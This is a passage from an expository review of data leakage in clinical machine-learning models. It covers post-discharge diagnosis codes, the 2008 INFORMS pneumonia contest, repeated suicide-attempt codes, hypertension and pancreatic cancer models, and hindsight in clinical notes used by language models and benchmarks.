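If the code appears for only 10% of the patients who die, the AUROC rises to 0.775. In real use, nobody has assigned the code yet, so its value is 0 for every patient and the AUROC is at best 0.75 again. It may be lower, because the developer trained the model's other weights alongside a code that supplied much of the predictive information they would otherwise have captured.

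A published model that uses the codes for cardiac arrest and palliative care may therefore lose most of its advantage over chance when retrained with properly timed codes, while one that uses only diabetes and high blood pressure may lose almost nothing. The review counts each as one study. Measuring the loss would require retraining each model and testing it against the original on the same patients. The result of 0.976 shows how much the full set of codes can reveal about death, but not that any of the 37 models relied on them that heavily.

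### Diagnoses that doctors already knew

The best defence of diagnosis codes is that doctors know many of the diagnoses from the start. The invented woman's asthma code dates from the Wednesday after her stay, but she had asthma long before Tuesday and could have told the triage nurse. Ramadan and colleagues accept this defence for chronic conditions that carry over from earlier visits, such as diabetes and hypertension, and for some new conditions that staff learn of shortly after the patient arrives, such as burns and broken limbs.

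This is a good reason to give a model the patient's medical history, but a weaker reason to take that history from the bill for the current stay. Diabetes may appear on the bill for the first time because a blood test on the third day revealed it. The coder's list may also depend on how the stay went, since a long illness produces more notes that might mention an old condition.

Codes from earlier admissions largely avoid these problems, as long as the developer checks that nobody edited them later in a dispute over payment. But about 43% of the 422,534 admissions had no earlier one, because they were the first in the dataset for each of the 180,640 patients. A model might then treat a new patient with severe diabetes as not having the disease. Another source is the problem list, where clinicians track a patient's conditions during care. Its entries can have times attached, but MIMIC does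 not include them.

Ramadan and colleagues could have tested this defence by restricting a model to the diagnosis codes from earlier admissions in MIMIC. This would have shown how much of the 0.976 came from knowledge that doctors already had.

### A contest in which the missing code gave the answer away

Deleting the codes that reveal the outcome can go wrong, as a contest in 2008 showed. INFORMS, an American society for operations research, gave contestants hospital records from 2003 and 2004 and asked them to find the patients with pneumonia in later records. In *Test files*, a post on the contest's blog, Street (2008) described how the organizers had hidden the answers. They removed every pneumonia code from the hospital file, and in the files on drugs and conditions they deleted every record that contained one. Street wrote that the purpose was "to (I hope) remove any leakers".

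Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe in *Medical Data Mining* how traces left by the deletion helped them win. Each hospital record could hold up to four diagnosis codes. The records below are invented.

| Patient's diagnoses | Codes before deletion | Codes after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1 | 0 |
| Pneumonia and diabetes | 2 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Broken hip and three other conditions | 4 | 4 |

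A patient seldom goes to hospital for no reason, so an empty list suggested that the patient had only pneumonia and that its code had been deleted. Many records had empty lists apparently because they were accounting entries, but another column showed which records concerned a medical condition. Every test record marked as medical that had no codes was a pneumonia case. A full list of four codes suggested that the patient did not have pneumonia, since deleting a pneumonia code would normally have left a free space.

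Rosset and colleagues found that a logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80 when the number of codes was an ordinary numerical input, which forces each additional code to change the log odds by the same amount. When they gave each possible number of codes its own weight, the AUROC rose to 0.88 because the model could fit zero separately. mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), notes on a lecture by Perlich, gives the higher figure as 0.90. Such a large gain from such a small change should make a developer suspicious.

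The winning entry also had an AUROC of 0.88, and Rosset and colleagues estimate that the leak alone would have achieved 0.84. According to KDnuggets' *LatentView among the winners at INFORMS 2008 Data Mining Contest* (2008), the runner-up, LatentView Analytics, announced an AUROC of 0.8304 for a model that it said scored patients' risk of catching pneumonia in hospital. A contestant could have beaten that model by looking only for the gaps. The task was also easier than the announcement suggests. Street had told contestants that the organizers had simplified it to finding patients with a pneumonia diagnosis, and that this made it much less clinically relevant.

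Contestants could benefit from the gap without noticing it. The winners' software, which builds new inputs automatically from several linked tables, reached 0.88 even without the input they had designed to capture the leak. They concluded that the software had probably found the pattern by itself. A hospital that tested such a model on held-out records would see the same high score, because those records would have the same gaps.

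The deletion leaked because it depended on the label. If X is the original record and Y is 1 for pneumonia, the contestants received X′ = g(X, Y), where g removes something only when Y is 1. Any trace of the removal is then information about Y. This fits the definition in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), which covers any information about the target that should not legitimately be available, whether or not it comes from the future. Perlich's lecture had a similar example from an online shop, where the people preparing the data removed all jewellery purchases before asking who buys jewellery. Customers whose total spending was then zero must have bought jewellery, because the data included only people who had bought something.

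A developer who removes the codes for brain death and cardiac arrest from MIMIC could still leave evidence that they were there. MIMIC numbers the diagnosis codes for each hospital stay in order, so a list that runs 1, 2, 4 shows that the third code was removed. Deleting the numbers would fix this, but the remaining diagnoses and the total number of codes would still come from after discharge.

Even if the deletion had left no traces, the 2008 contest would not have tested whether models could predict pneumonia before it began. Rosset and colleagues note that the hospital records included information that staff had added after the pneumonia began. A proper test would have used only what the hospital knew about each patient up to a certain date to predict who developed pneumonia afterwards, but the data lacked the precise times this requires.

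### Several codes for one suicide attempt

Codes from earlier visits can also leak if the outcome is a new code for the same condition. Suppose a patient attempts suicide on a Monday and receives a code in the emergency department that day, another on the ward on Tuesday, and a third at a follow-up visit two weeks later. A model that runs on Monday night and predicts another code within 90 days would be right, although the patient made only one attempt. All the model's inputs predate the prediction, so checking the dates would not reveal the problem.

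Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, measured how often repeated suicide-attempt codes refer to the same attempt. They randomly selected 300 patients from a large Boston health system who had two such codes between 1 and 90 days apart. Two reviewers read the notes for 1,015 pairs of consecutive codes from these patients. In 835 pairs (82.3%), both codes referred to the same attempt.

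| First code | Second code | Pairs | Pairs with a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Emergency department | 274 | 134 (49%) |
| Emergency department | Elsewhere | 176 | 10 (6%) |
| Elsewhere | Emergency department | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 542 | 14 (3%) |

The method of the attempt did little to distinguish repeats from new attempts. When the two codes recorded different methods, only 21% of pairs referred to separate attempts, compared with 17% when the method was the same. ICD-10 has a marker for follow-up encounters, but only 210 of the second codes carried it. Even if all 210 were repeats, the marker would identify only about a quarter of the 835.

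The time between codes was more informative. The median interval was one day across all pairs and 35 days for pairs with a new attempt. Bentley and colleagues used this difference to derive a rule that counts a code as a new attempt if an emergency department assigned it at least five days after the previous one. In their sample, 90% of codes that met the rule referred to a new attempt.

The rule reduces the leak but misses some real attempts. It leaves out the 24 new attempts in the table whose second code came from outside an emergency department, and any that came within five days of the last code. The 82.3% should not be applied to all repeated codes, because the researchers deliberately chose patients with codes close together. They did not train a prediction model, so their study does not show how much the repeats have inflated published results.

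Some developers avoid the problem by predicting only the first code in each patient's record. Delphi-2M similarly keeps only the first appearance of each diagnosis. When the outcome is suicide attempts, this excludes people who have already made one, and Bentley and colleagues point out that these patients may be at the highest risk.

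## Predicting a disease that is already being treated or investigated

Predicting only the first code for a disease avoids the problem of repeated codes, but by then the patient may have had the disease for years and may already have been taking drugs for it. Prescriptions, tests and referrals can therefore come before the first code and predict it very well.

### New hypertension in Maine

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, tried to predict who in Maine would be first diagnosed with hypertension (high blood pressure) in the next calendar year. Their data came from a network that pools records from hospitals, health centres and more than 400 outpatient practices, and covers almost 95% of the state's population.

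The model was trained on the 2013 records of 823,627 people who had no hypertension code before 2014, then tested on the 2014 records of 680,810 people who had none before 2015. In the first group, 11.2% received a hypertension code in 2014. In the second, 8.8% received one in 2015.

The model was XGBoost with 500 decision trees. A statistical filter and the training procedure selected 169 of 15,280 possible inputs. Of these, 98 were prescriptions. The rest were 30 diagnoses, 19 measures of how much care the person had used, 14 socioeconomic variables, six laboratory tests, age and sex.

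Ye and colleagues' hypertension model had an AUROC of 0.917 on the training cohort and 0.870 on the test cohort, while earlier hypertension models had reached 0.71 to 0.81. Of the 41,329 people in the highest risk category, 51% received a hypertension code within the year, compared with 1.2% of the 381,544 in the lowest. They drew attention to diabetes, heart disease, drugs for depression and anxiety, and local levels of education and income. The model was already in use in Maine when they published.

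Age explains part of this result. About 89% of the people in the lowest risk category were under 35, and a model can easily rank a healthy 25-year-old below a 70-year-old. Among people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.744.

### Blood pressure drugs among the leading predictors

Three years later, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos published a critical letter in the same journal, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021). They pointed out that five of the top six predictors in the full ranking in the article's supplement were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. They argued that the model might be finding people who already had hypertension but whose records did not yet mention it. The journal invited the article's corresponding author to reply but received no response.

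The ranking is good evidence that the model relied on these drugs, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.870 AUROC came from them. The critics, who did not have the data, asked Ye and colleagues to report the AUROC after dealing with the leak. Their example, from other data, was a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when they removed mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission to intensive care. One leaked input can therefore matter a great deal, but the drop in the Maine model could be a different size.

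Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that one such drug is enough for a physician to infer hypertension. Doctors also prescribe lisinopril and losartan for heart failure and diabetic kidney disease, and amlodipine for angina. Some people taking these drugs will have had normal blood pressure in 2013 and developed hypertension later.

### How an old disease enters the data as a new one

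Suppose a man has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure since 2009. In 2013 he sees a doctor once, about a sprained knee. The clinic renews his prescription but enters a code only for the knee. At a check-up in February 2014, another doctor enters a code for hypertension. The Maine data begin on 1 January 2013, so they contain no earlier hypertension code for him, and he appears in the training table as someone who developed hypertension in 2014. A model that gives him a high score correctly predicts the code, but he and his doctor already know he has hypertension.

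Ye and colleagues acknowledged that some people with hypertension may have had no recorded diagnosis, and concluded that their study would underestimate how common the condition is. These missing diagnoses also inflate the number of new cases when they are eventually recorded.

The published figures suggest that this happened often. The training cohort had at most one year of earlier records to check for a hypertension code, and the test cohort had two. The training cohort included 112,709 people aged 65 or over, and the test cohort included 46,611. Many older people with long-standing hypertension were probably counted as free of it in the training cohort but excluded from the test cohort because of the extra year of records.

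The rate of new cases in Maine is also very high. Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues (2024), in *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, studied 17,852 Norwegian adults whose measured blood pressure was below the threshold for hypertension at the start. Over 11 years 24% developed it, or about 2.5% a year. The 11.2% in Maine is more than four times as high, although nearly half of that cohort was under 35. The two studies differ in country, period and definition, and the Maine cohort includes only people who had used medical care. Even so, such a large difference is hard to explain unless many of the Maine cases were not new.

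Some of those old cases will have been people with unnoticed high blood pressure, and a model that finds them is useful. To separate them from people already on treatment, a developer could exclude anyone with a prescription for a blood pressure drug at the prediction time. A normal blood pressure reading is not enough to rule out treatment, because the drug may be keeping it normal.

*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* uses the drugs as the outcome instead. It followed 13,519 men who were free of hypertension in 2014 and counted a man as a new case when a pharmacy dispensed a blood pressure drug to him. The dispensing date shows when treatment started, not when hypertension began. The AUROC was about 0.77, and XGBoost did no better than logistic regression. This makes it less likely that the choice of algorithm explains the high AUROC in Maine, though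 a ten-year forecast for men is a different task. Use of medical care was among the leading predictors, perhaps because a man has to see a doctor to get a prescription.

### The last months before a pancreatic cancer diagnosis

In models that predict pancreatic cancer, an input is more likely to come from investigating the disease than from treating it. Doctors usually find this cancer late, when few patients survive five years, so earlier warning would be valuable. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of diagnosis codes from Danish hospitals. Their data covered 6.2 million patients, including 23,985 with pancreatic cancer. The best model, a transformer, predicted cancer within three years with an AUROC of 0.879.

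Patients received far more codes as the diagnosis approached:

| Time before cancer diagnosis | Codes in the Danish data | Codes per patient per three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 38,109 | 0.8 |
| 3 to 6 months | 27,131 | 1.1 |
| 0 to 3 months | 95,358 | 4.0 |

The codes that contributed most in the last six months included jaundice, abdominal pain, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs. Placido and colleagues note that a trained clinician would already suspect pancreatic cancer from many of the late codes, and that a code such as "neoplasm of the digestive tract" may be an indirect form of the label. For predictions made further ahead, type 2 diabetes contributed more.

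To limit the influence of the late codes, they used an exclusion gap. They removed every code from the last three, six or twelve months before each cancer diagnosis and trained the models again. If a patient's diagnosis was on 1 October, a three-month gap removed everything after 1 July. The AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.843 with a three-month gap, 0.829 with six months and 0.827 with twelve. (The abstract gives 0.83 for three months.)

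The loss is much larger among the people with the very highest scores, who are the only ones a screening programme would investigate. Placido and colleagues considered the 1,000 highest-risk people out of a million, all aged 50 or over. With all codes, about 320 of the 1,000 would develop pancreatic cancer within a year. With the three-month gap, about 70 would, so the PPV falls from 32% to 7%. AUROC falls only slightly because it averages over all pairs of patients, most of which include nobody near the top of the list. The late codes matter most near the top, where people a few weeks from diagnosis are very likely to be.

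Placido and colleagues treat the 70 as a conservative estimate of how many patients the model would newly identify as high-risk. A PPV of 7% is impressive for such a rare cancer. But some of those 70 patients may already have been under investigation despite the three-month gap, since some investigations take longer and doctors may already be monitoring people with known risks such as chronic pancreatitis.

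The small difference between the six-month and twelve-month gaps is limited evidence that six months is long enough to exclude most investigations, because a later model's performance fell more over the same period. In *Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer Using Multimodal Learning on Electronic Health Records* (2025), the AUROC fell from 0.745 six months before diagnosis to 0.678 at twelve months for women, and from 0.730 to 0.676 for men. An exclusion gap can't show whether this happened because investigations were still leaving traces at six months or simply because the disease had produced fewer signs at twelve.

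The American part of Placido and colleagues' study shows that a diagnosis code can reflect suspicion of a disease rather than a confirmed diagnosis. In the records of the Department of Veterans Affairs, only 32.4% of patients with a pancreatic cancer code also appeared in the department's cancer registry. One reason the researchers give is that staff used the code for screening or evaluation visits. They therefore counted a patient as a case only if both sources recorded the cancer. The Danish model had an AUROC of 0.710 on these veterans, and retraining on their records raised it to 0.775. Placido and colleagues suggest that the two systems differ in how often staff record codes, when people seek care and how billing affects the record.

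### A pancreatic cancer score that also rises with ovarian cancer

If a model's score partly reflects worrying abdominal symptoms, it should also be high for patients with other diseases that cause them. Reincke and Aghaeepour (2025), in *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records*, took a published model that predicts pancreatic cancer from code sequences and tested it on a separate group of 2.3 million patients. Its scores predicted pancreatic cancer but were also correlated with ovarian cancer. The researchers attribute this to confounders, which are factors linked to both outcomes, and show in a simulation that these make a single-outcome model less specific.

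A model can do this even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose that of 1,000 women with codes for abdominal pain and weight loss, ten have pancreatic cancer and ten have ovarian cancer. A model trained only on pancreatic cancer correctly gives each woman a 1% risk of pancreatic cancer. If the hospital then scans only the pancreas, it may miss the ten ovarian cancers. Scoring the women with ovarian cancer too high adds little to the model's training loss, because they are a tiny part of the large group labelled "no pancreatic cancer".

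Reincke and Aghaeepour then trained a model to predict several cancers at once. Ovarian cancer had its own label, so the model benefited from learning to distinguish it from pancreatic cancer. This improved specificity and preserved performance. But the correlation doesn't prove that the original model detected doctors' investigations. Age raises the risk of both cancers, and both can cause abdominal symptoms before anyone investigates. A model with several outcomes could also learn to tell a gynaecological investigation from a pancreatic one, and so become more specific without giving an earlier warning.

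### When an early symptom is a useful warning

In another pair of invented cases, a woman mentions weight loss at a diabetes clinic in March. A nurse records it, nobody follows it up, and she is diagnosed with pancreatic cancer in November. A man sees his doctor about weight loss in September. The doctor orders a scan the same day, and the man receives the same diagnosis in October. The weight-loss code predicts cancer in both records, but an alert based on it could help only the woman.

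A three-month exclusion gap correctly keeps her code and removes his. But it would have kept his code too if he had waited four months for the scan, and it would have removed hers, a good warning, if another doctor had happened to find her cancer in May. These errors would occur because the gap depends only on the time until diagnosis, while the value of an alert depends on what doctors were already doing when it appeared.

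A more direct check would be to read the charts of the highest-scoring patients and record whether anyone had already ordered a scan or made a referral by the time of the prediction. The developer could then report the PPV separately for patients who had neither. This would still miss suspicions that the database doesn't capture. The Danish registry has no records from general practitioners, for example, so a patient's first hospital code may exist only because a general practitioner was worried. Placido and colleagues removed codes marked as referrals or temporary, but the visits that followed a referral remained in the data.

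There are good reasons to keep some patients whom a doctor has already begun to investigate. Investigations stall, and a patient may report pain at one clinic and weight loss at another without any doctor knowing about both. An alert could still bring the diagnosis forward by several weeks. Developers who claim this benefit should measure the time saved, because neither AUROC nor PPV measures it. They should do the same when they add new inputs. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, found that adding drug histories improved predictions for veterans. Some of those drugs may treat early symptoms of the cancer, in which case the drug records are useful only if nobody has yet connected the symptoms. Sepsis models that use antibiotic orders have the same problem over hours instead of months.

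Data from an investigation are legitimate inputs when the model is meant to help with that investigation. *Differentiating Ductal Adenocarcinoma of the Pancreas from Benign Conditions* describes a model for patients whom primary care had referred to a specialist centre, so a problem was already suspected. The model uses symptoms such as jaundice and weight loss, along with blood tests, to distinguish pancreatic cancer from benign conditions that look similar.

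### Current and future kidney disease

Many published models make no forecast. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies that used machine learning for chronic kidney disease. It counted a study as future-oriented only if it had an identifiable starting time, inputs available by then, and a kidney outcome that came a meaningful interval later. Only 46 studies (27.2%) had a part that met this standard. Another 122 (72.2%) detected or classified disease that was already present.

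Suleiman and colleagues say that researchers often use "prediction" for both tasks, but the 72.2% doesn't measure how many studies mislabelled their task. The search also included the words "diagnosis" and "classification", so some of the 122 studies may have been described accurately. It covered only Scopus and only publications since 2021. The figure does show that a reader can't assume that a kidney disease model with a high AUROC forecasts future disease.

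Doctors routinely assess kidney disease by estimating how fast the kidneys filter blood, mainly from creatinine in a blood test. A model that uses today's creatinine to detect kidney disease today is close to repeating that calculation, so it can easily score well without predicting future disease. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses the same estimate, along with age, sex and a urine test, to predict whether people with known kidney disease will later have kidney failure.

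Even the review's rules about timing would not have exposed the problem in Maine, because Ye and colleagues had a clear starting time, inputs from the year before it and an outcome in the year after. Suleiman and colleagues have a separate category for predicting new disease, which requires participants to be free of the disease at the start. In Maine, the only evidence that participants were free of it was the absence of a code in their records.

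## Clinical notes that tell a language model the outcome

Doctors write in their notes what they think is wrong with a patient, which codes and prescriptions show only indirectly. A model that reads notes can therefore find the outcome in a sentence where a clinician expects, plans for or reports it.

### What each kind of note can reveal

The times below are typical, and the wording is invented.

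| Note | When staff write it | Wording that could reveal an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Triage note | Minutes after arrival | "Sent in by family doctor, possible sepsis" |
| Admission note, or "history and physical" | First hours, often signed later | "Family asks for no intensive care" |
| Progress note | Usually daily | "Comfort measures only" or "home tomorrow" |
| Radiology report | Hours after the scan | "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe" |
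| Discharge summary | At the end of the stay or later | "Patient deceased" |

"Comfort measures only" means that the team has stopped trying to prolong the patient's life. These words, like a do-not-resuscitate order, can predict death well, but the patient's own team learns nothing new from them.

Notes are harder to filter by time than blood results because their text can change. The physician who treated the hypothetical woman with sepsis began a note at 11:25 and signed it at 16:50. If a database stores the final text under the time the note was started, a model that scores her at 12:00 can use a sentence the physician added at 16:00.

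Excluding certain types of note has a similar weakness, because clinicians copy text from one note to another. A developer might drop all palliative care consultations and still leave their recommendations in the ward doctor's progress notes. Templates can also reveal an outcome. If a hospital's summary for patients who died has a heading for the time of death, deleting the time leaves the heading. The record of a palliative care note shows that somebody asked for the consultation, even if the text is removed. A long note may show that the case was complicated.

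### Three models and the text they read

Three well-known models differ in which notes they use and when they use them. All three are based on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Developers first train such a model on large amounts of unlabelled text (pre-training) and then on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning).

*ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) predicted readmission within 30 days. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) describes CORe, a model that used notes that imitate admission notes to predict what would happen during a hospital stay. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, which was trained on notes from a New York hospital system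 and also run on new patients.

| Model and outcome | Text | When that text exists | Data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, readmission | Discharge summary | End of the stay or later | 34,560 patients, MIMIC-III | 0.714 |
| ClinicalBERT, readmission | Notes from the first 2 or 3 days | During the stay | Same source, without patients who had already left | 0.674 or 0.672 |
| CORe, death in hospital | Early sections of the discharge summary | End of the stay or later | 48,745 notes, MIMIC-III | 0.840 |
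| NYUTron, readmission | Discharge note | End of the stay or later | 413,845 patients | 0.80 on later notes, 0.787 in live use |
| NYUTron, death in hospital | Admission note | Start of the stay | 371,922 patients | 0.949 |

A discharge summary should not be used to predict death during the same stay, because whoever wrote it knew whether the patient died. It can be used to predict readmission if the model runs once the summary is finished, because the patient has not yet come back. Huang and colleagues excluded stays that ended in death, since those patients could not be readmitted.

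They also point out that staff may write the summary after the patient has left, when it is too late to change hospital care, so they tested early notes. The AUROC was about 0.04 lower with those notes, but it varied about as much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.038), and the two tests covered different patients. The study is therefore weak evidence that summaries predict readmission better than early notes.

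ClinicalBERT also shows how the amount of writing can enter a prediction. The model reads a limited length of text at once, so it scores a patient's notes in n pieces and combines the scores:

risk = (P_max + P_mean × n/2) / (1 + n/2).

P_max is the highest score of any piece of text, and P_mean is the average. If two patients both have a highest score of 0.8 and an average of 0.5, the one with two pieces of text gets a risk of 0.65 and the one with ten gets 0.55. Huang and colleagues chose the formula so that one stray high score in a long record would count for less. But the highest score also tends to rise as pieces are added, so longer notes could raise or lower the predicted risk.

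### A simulated admission note

CORe's developers wanted to support doctors at the start of a hospital stay, but public databases contained few admission notes. So they took discharge summaries and kept only the sections with information doctors would have at admission, such as the main complaint, present illness, medical history, physical examination and medications on admission. These notes averaged about 400 words. Some still revealed that the patient had died, so the developers also filtered out phrases such as "patient deceased".

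Besides death, CORe predicted diagnosis codes (AUROC 0.835), procedures (0.877) and length of stay in four bands (0.725). Most of the coded diseases were already mentioned in the simulated notes. Van Aken and colleagues attribute this mainly to chronic diseases and to conditions that doctors had identified before intensive care, for example in the emergency department. CORe did more than copy the names of diseases, because its AUROC was 0.824 for diagnoses not mentioned in the text, compared with 0.871 for those that were.

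Doctors who checked 20 of CORe's predictions found that it didn't treat life-threatening measurements, such as a temperature above 105 °F (40.6 °C), as a sign of a higher risk of death. Its AUROC of 0.840 for death must therefore come largely from other parts of the text. The AUROC doesn't show how much comes from legitimate predictors, such as age and previous cancer, and how much comes from the wording of a medical history that a doctor wrote after the patient died.

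### NYUTron on new patients

NYUTron predicted readmission from real discharge notes, not simulated ones. From January to April 2022, it scored each note when the physician signed it, and nobody acted on the scores. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission within 30 days, and NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these, a sensitivity of 82%. The PPV was 21%, so it flagged about 13,000 discharges, or 45% of the total.

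This is good evidence that the model works with text available when it runs, but weaker evidence that its predictions would help anyone. Six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly flagged and judged 61 to be unplanned and 27 preventable. If those 100 are typical, about one in 18 flagged discharges led to a preventable readmission.

The model gave planned readmissions an average score of 82%, compared with 32% for unplanned ones. A discharge note may well mention that a patient is due back for surgery or chemotherapy, and a model can learn to find such sentences. This information is available when the model makes its prediction, but the team that arranged the return doesn't need a forecast. Jiang and colleagues could show how much this matters by reporting the AUROC for unplanned readmissions alone.

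They also compared NYUTron with six physicians on 20 discharge summaries. The model identified 9 of the 11 patients who came back, while the median physician identified half. The model and the median physician each wrongly flagged one of the nine others. With so few cases, this is at most a hint that the model uses something in the notes that doctors overlook.

NYUTron reached 0.949 when predicting death in hospital from admission notes, but this was tested only on retrospective data. An admission note is a legitimate source if the dataset contains the version that existed at prediction time, though that version may still record that the patient came to hospital for end-of-life care. The comparison model scored lower, but its 13 structured inputs did not include whether the patient was on a ventilator. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show how much NYUTron gained from doctors' opinions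 and how much from basic facts that the other model lacked.

### Hindsight in the early sections of a summary

A doctor writing a discharge summary already knows the diagnosis. The triage nurse recorded "cough, fever" for the invented woman. On Saturday, a doctor might begin the woman's summary with "fever, cough and new confusion" and leave out the sore knee she had also mentioned. The summary would describe Tuesday morning accurately, but the doctor would have chosen the details that fit sepsis.

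In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much easier such text makes diagnosis. They gave four openly available large language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. The models had to choose each patient's main diagnosis from 50 groups, without any training on the task.

| Description of the patient | Correct diagnosis | Correct after deletion of diagnosis terms |
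|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the time before hospital, written by a language model from the finished record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The models were 14 points more accurate with the language model's summary than with the triage record, and 20 points more accurate with the discharge history than with the triage record. On 1,091 other patients, the gains were 11 and 18 points. Rewriting the triage record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the style of the text explains little of these gains.

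Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC has no emergency physician's note from the time of arrival, and a physician would have asked the woman questions that a triage nurse did not. Some of what the discharge history adds is therefore information a physician would have gathered in the first hour.

The size of the gap also depends on the models. They gained almost nothing from the vital signs and medical history in the triage record, and a stronger model might gain more. When the researchers reworded one model's instructions, its advantage from the discharge history fell from 21 points to 7. The direction of the effect is well supported, but 20 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

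Researchers at a hospital system with real admission notes could settle much of this by comparing, for the same patients, predictions from the note signed on the first day with predictions from the history in the later summary. Jiang and colleagues had both admission and discharge notes, so their data might allow the comparison.

Hindsight matters less when the aim is only to rank models. Zhu and colleagues also tested six language-model agents that could order examinations before giving a diagnosis. The agents' accuracy was 7 points higher with the language model's summary than with the triage record, and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history, but their ranking hardly changed.

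### Masking words

Such tests usually hide the name of the diagnosis as a precaution. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, deleting diagnosis terms lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points for every description and left the differences in accuracy between descriptions almost unchanged. The remaining clues include words such as "melena", the black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause. A patient might have reported this on arrival, or the summary's author might have mentioned it because the bleeding turned out to be important. A list of forbidden terms cannot separate these cases because the word is the same in both.

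Filters also miss diagnosis names. A language model used as a filter rejected 35% of the generated summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 47% of those it accepted still contained a diagnosis word. *VeriDx* (2026), which tests step-by-step diagnosis, uses this kind of check and removes phrases that directly state the confirmed diagnosis.

Replacing diagnosis terms with a placeholder can make the leak worse. When Zhu and colleagues did this to the summaries, the accuracy of a simple text classifier trained on them rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. The placeholder shows where a diagnosis used to be, as the empty code lists did in the 2008 pneumonia contest. Deleting the terms did not raise accuracy.

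*MMRareBench* (2026), a test on rare diseases, replaces the main diagnosis with a placeholder in some tasks. It also removes the title, abstract and conclusion of each case, and automated checks for leaks and other faults discard about 30% of the candidate questions. A model not trained on the test's format may have less chance to exploit the placeholders than Zhu and colleagues' classifier had.

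### Cutting off notes by date

In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They excluded late notes by date, but a version of BERT still relied heavily on words about discharge. When they masked those words and retrained the model, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, sensitivity fell from 68% to 57%, and PPV rose from 61% to 66%.

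The rule for excluding notes may have revealed the outcome. For patients who left the day after surgery, the researchers used only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who left on day five could have notes from days one, two and three, which no patient in the next-day group had. A phrase such as "second day after surgery" would identify someone who had stayed, and the amount of text might too. Masking words about discharge does not remove these clues. A safer rule would use only notes from the day of surgery for every patient.

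Cho and colleagues also combined the notes with structured data. After masking, three of their four combined models flagged nobody at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the masking, but the reported results imply that the share of patients who went home the next day also differed, at 22% in the comparison before masking and about 4% in the one after. That difference alone could make a model stop flagging patients, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of masking.

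### Diagnoses already in the record

Even with a sound cutoff time, clinical notes still contain any diagnoses that staff had already written down. For *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in admission. They excluded anything dated after admission and took the labels from the emergency visit instead of the discharge. A separate language model then judged whether the evidence available at admission supported each label. It judged only 33% of the labels to be fully supported, and the main test uses those labels.

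The cutoff is based on the time an event happened, but radiology reports became readable a median of 1.8 hours after that. Li and colleagues therefore describe their inputs as an upper limit on what a doctor could have read by the cutoff.

The input contained 43% of the fully supported diagnoses word for word. Language models without special training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of those they had to infer. A clinician who read the same records found 45% of the word-for-word diagnoses and 48% of those that required inference. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly extract diagnoses already written down.

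The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers conflict with the paper's main results. In those results, Claude Opus 4.8 finds 83% of all fully supported diagnoses, which is impossible if it found at most 65% of one part and 31% of the other. The clinician's overall figure of 68% is also inconsistent with the clinician's figures for the two parts. The analyses must have differed in their patients or in how they counted a match, so the contrast between models and clinician needs checking before anyone relies on it.

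A model that extracts a diagnosis from a radiology report available at admission is not using information from after the time of prediction. It could help if nobody on the clinical team has opened the report. Otherwise the model repeats what its user has already read, and a high score on such diagnoses shows little about whether it can give an early warning.

### Test notes in the training text

A language model's pre-training data may also have included the test patients' notes. This problem is separate from the choice of inputs, because a model given a proper admission note could still have memorised how that patient's summary ended.

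Developers who control the pre-training can prevent this by leaving out the test data. Huang and colleagues split the MIMIC-III stays into five parts and excluded the test part from pre-training each time. Van Aken and colleagues used MIMIC-III summaries only from their training set, which was essential because their method teaches the model to tell whether an admission text and a discharge text belong to the same patient.

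DischargeBERT, one of the models compared with CORe, was pre-trained on text that included all the test notes. It predicted death slightly better than CORe (0.845 against 0.840), but CORe did better on the other three tasks. BioBERT, a similar model without that pre-training, scored 0.826 for predicting death. Part of DischargeBERT's lead over BioBERT may come from learning how doctors write in general, so these figures do not show how much it memorised about particular patients.

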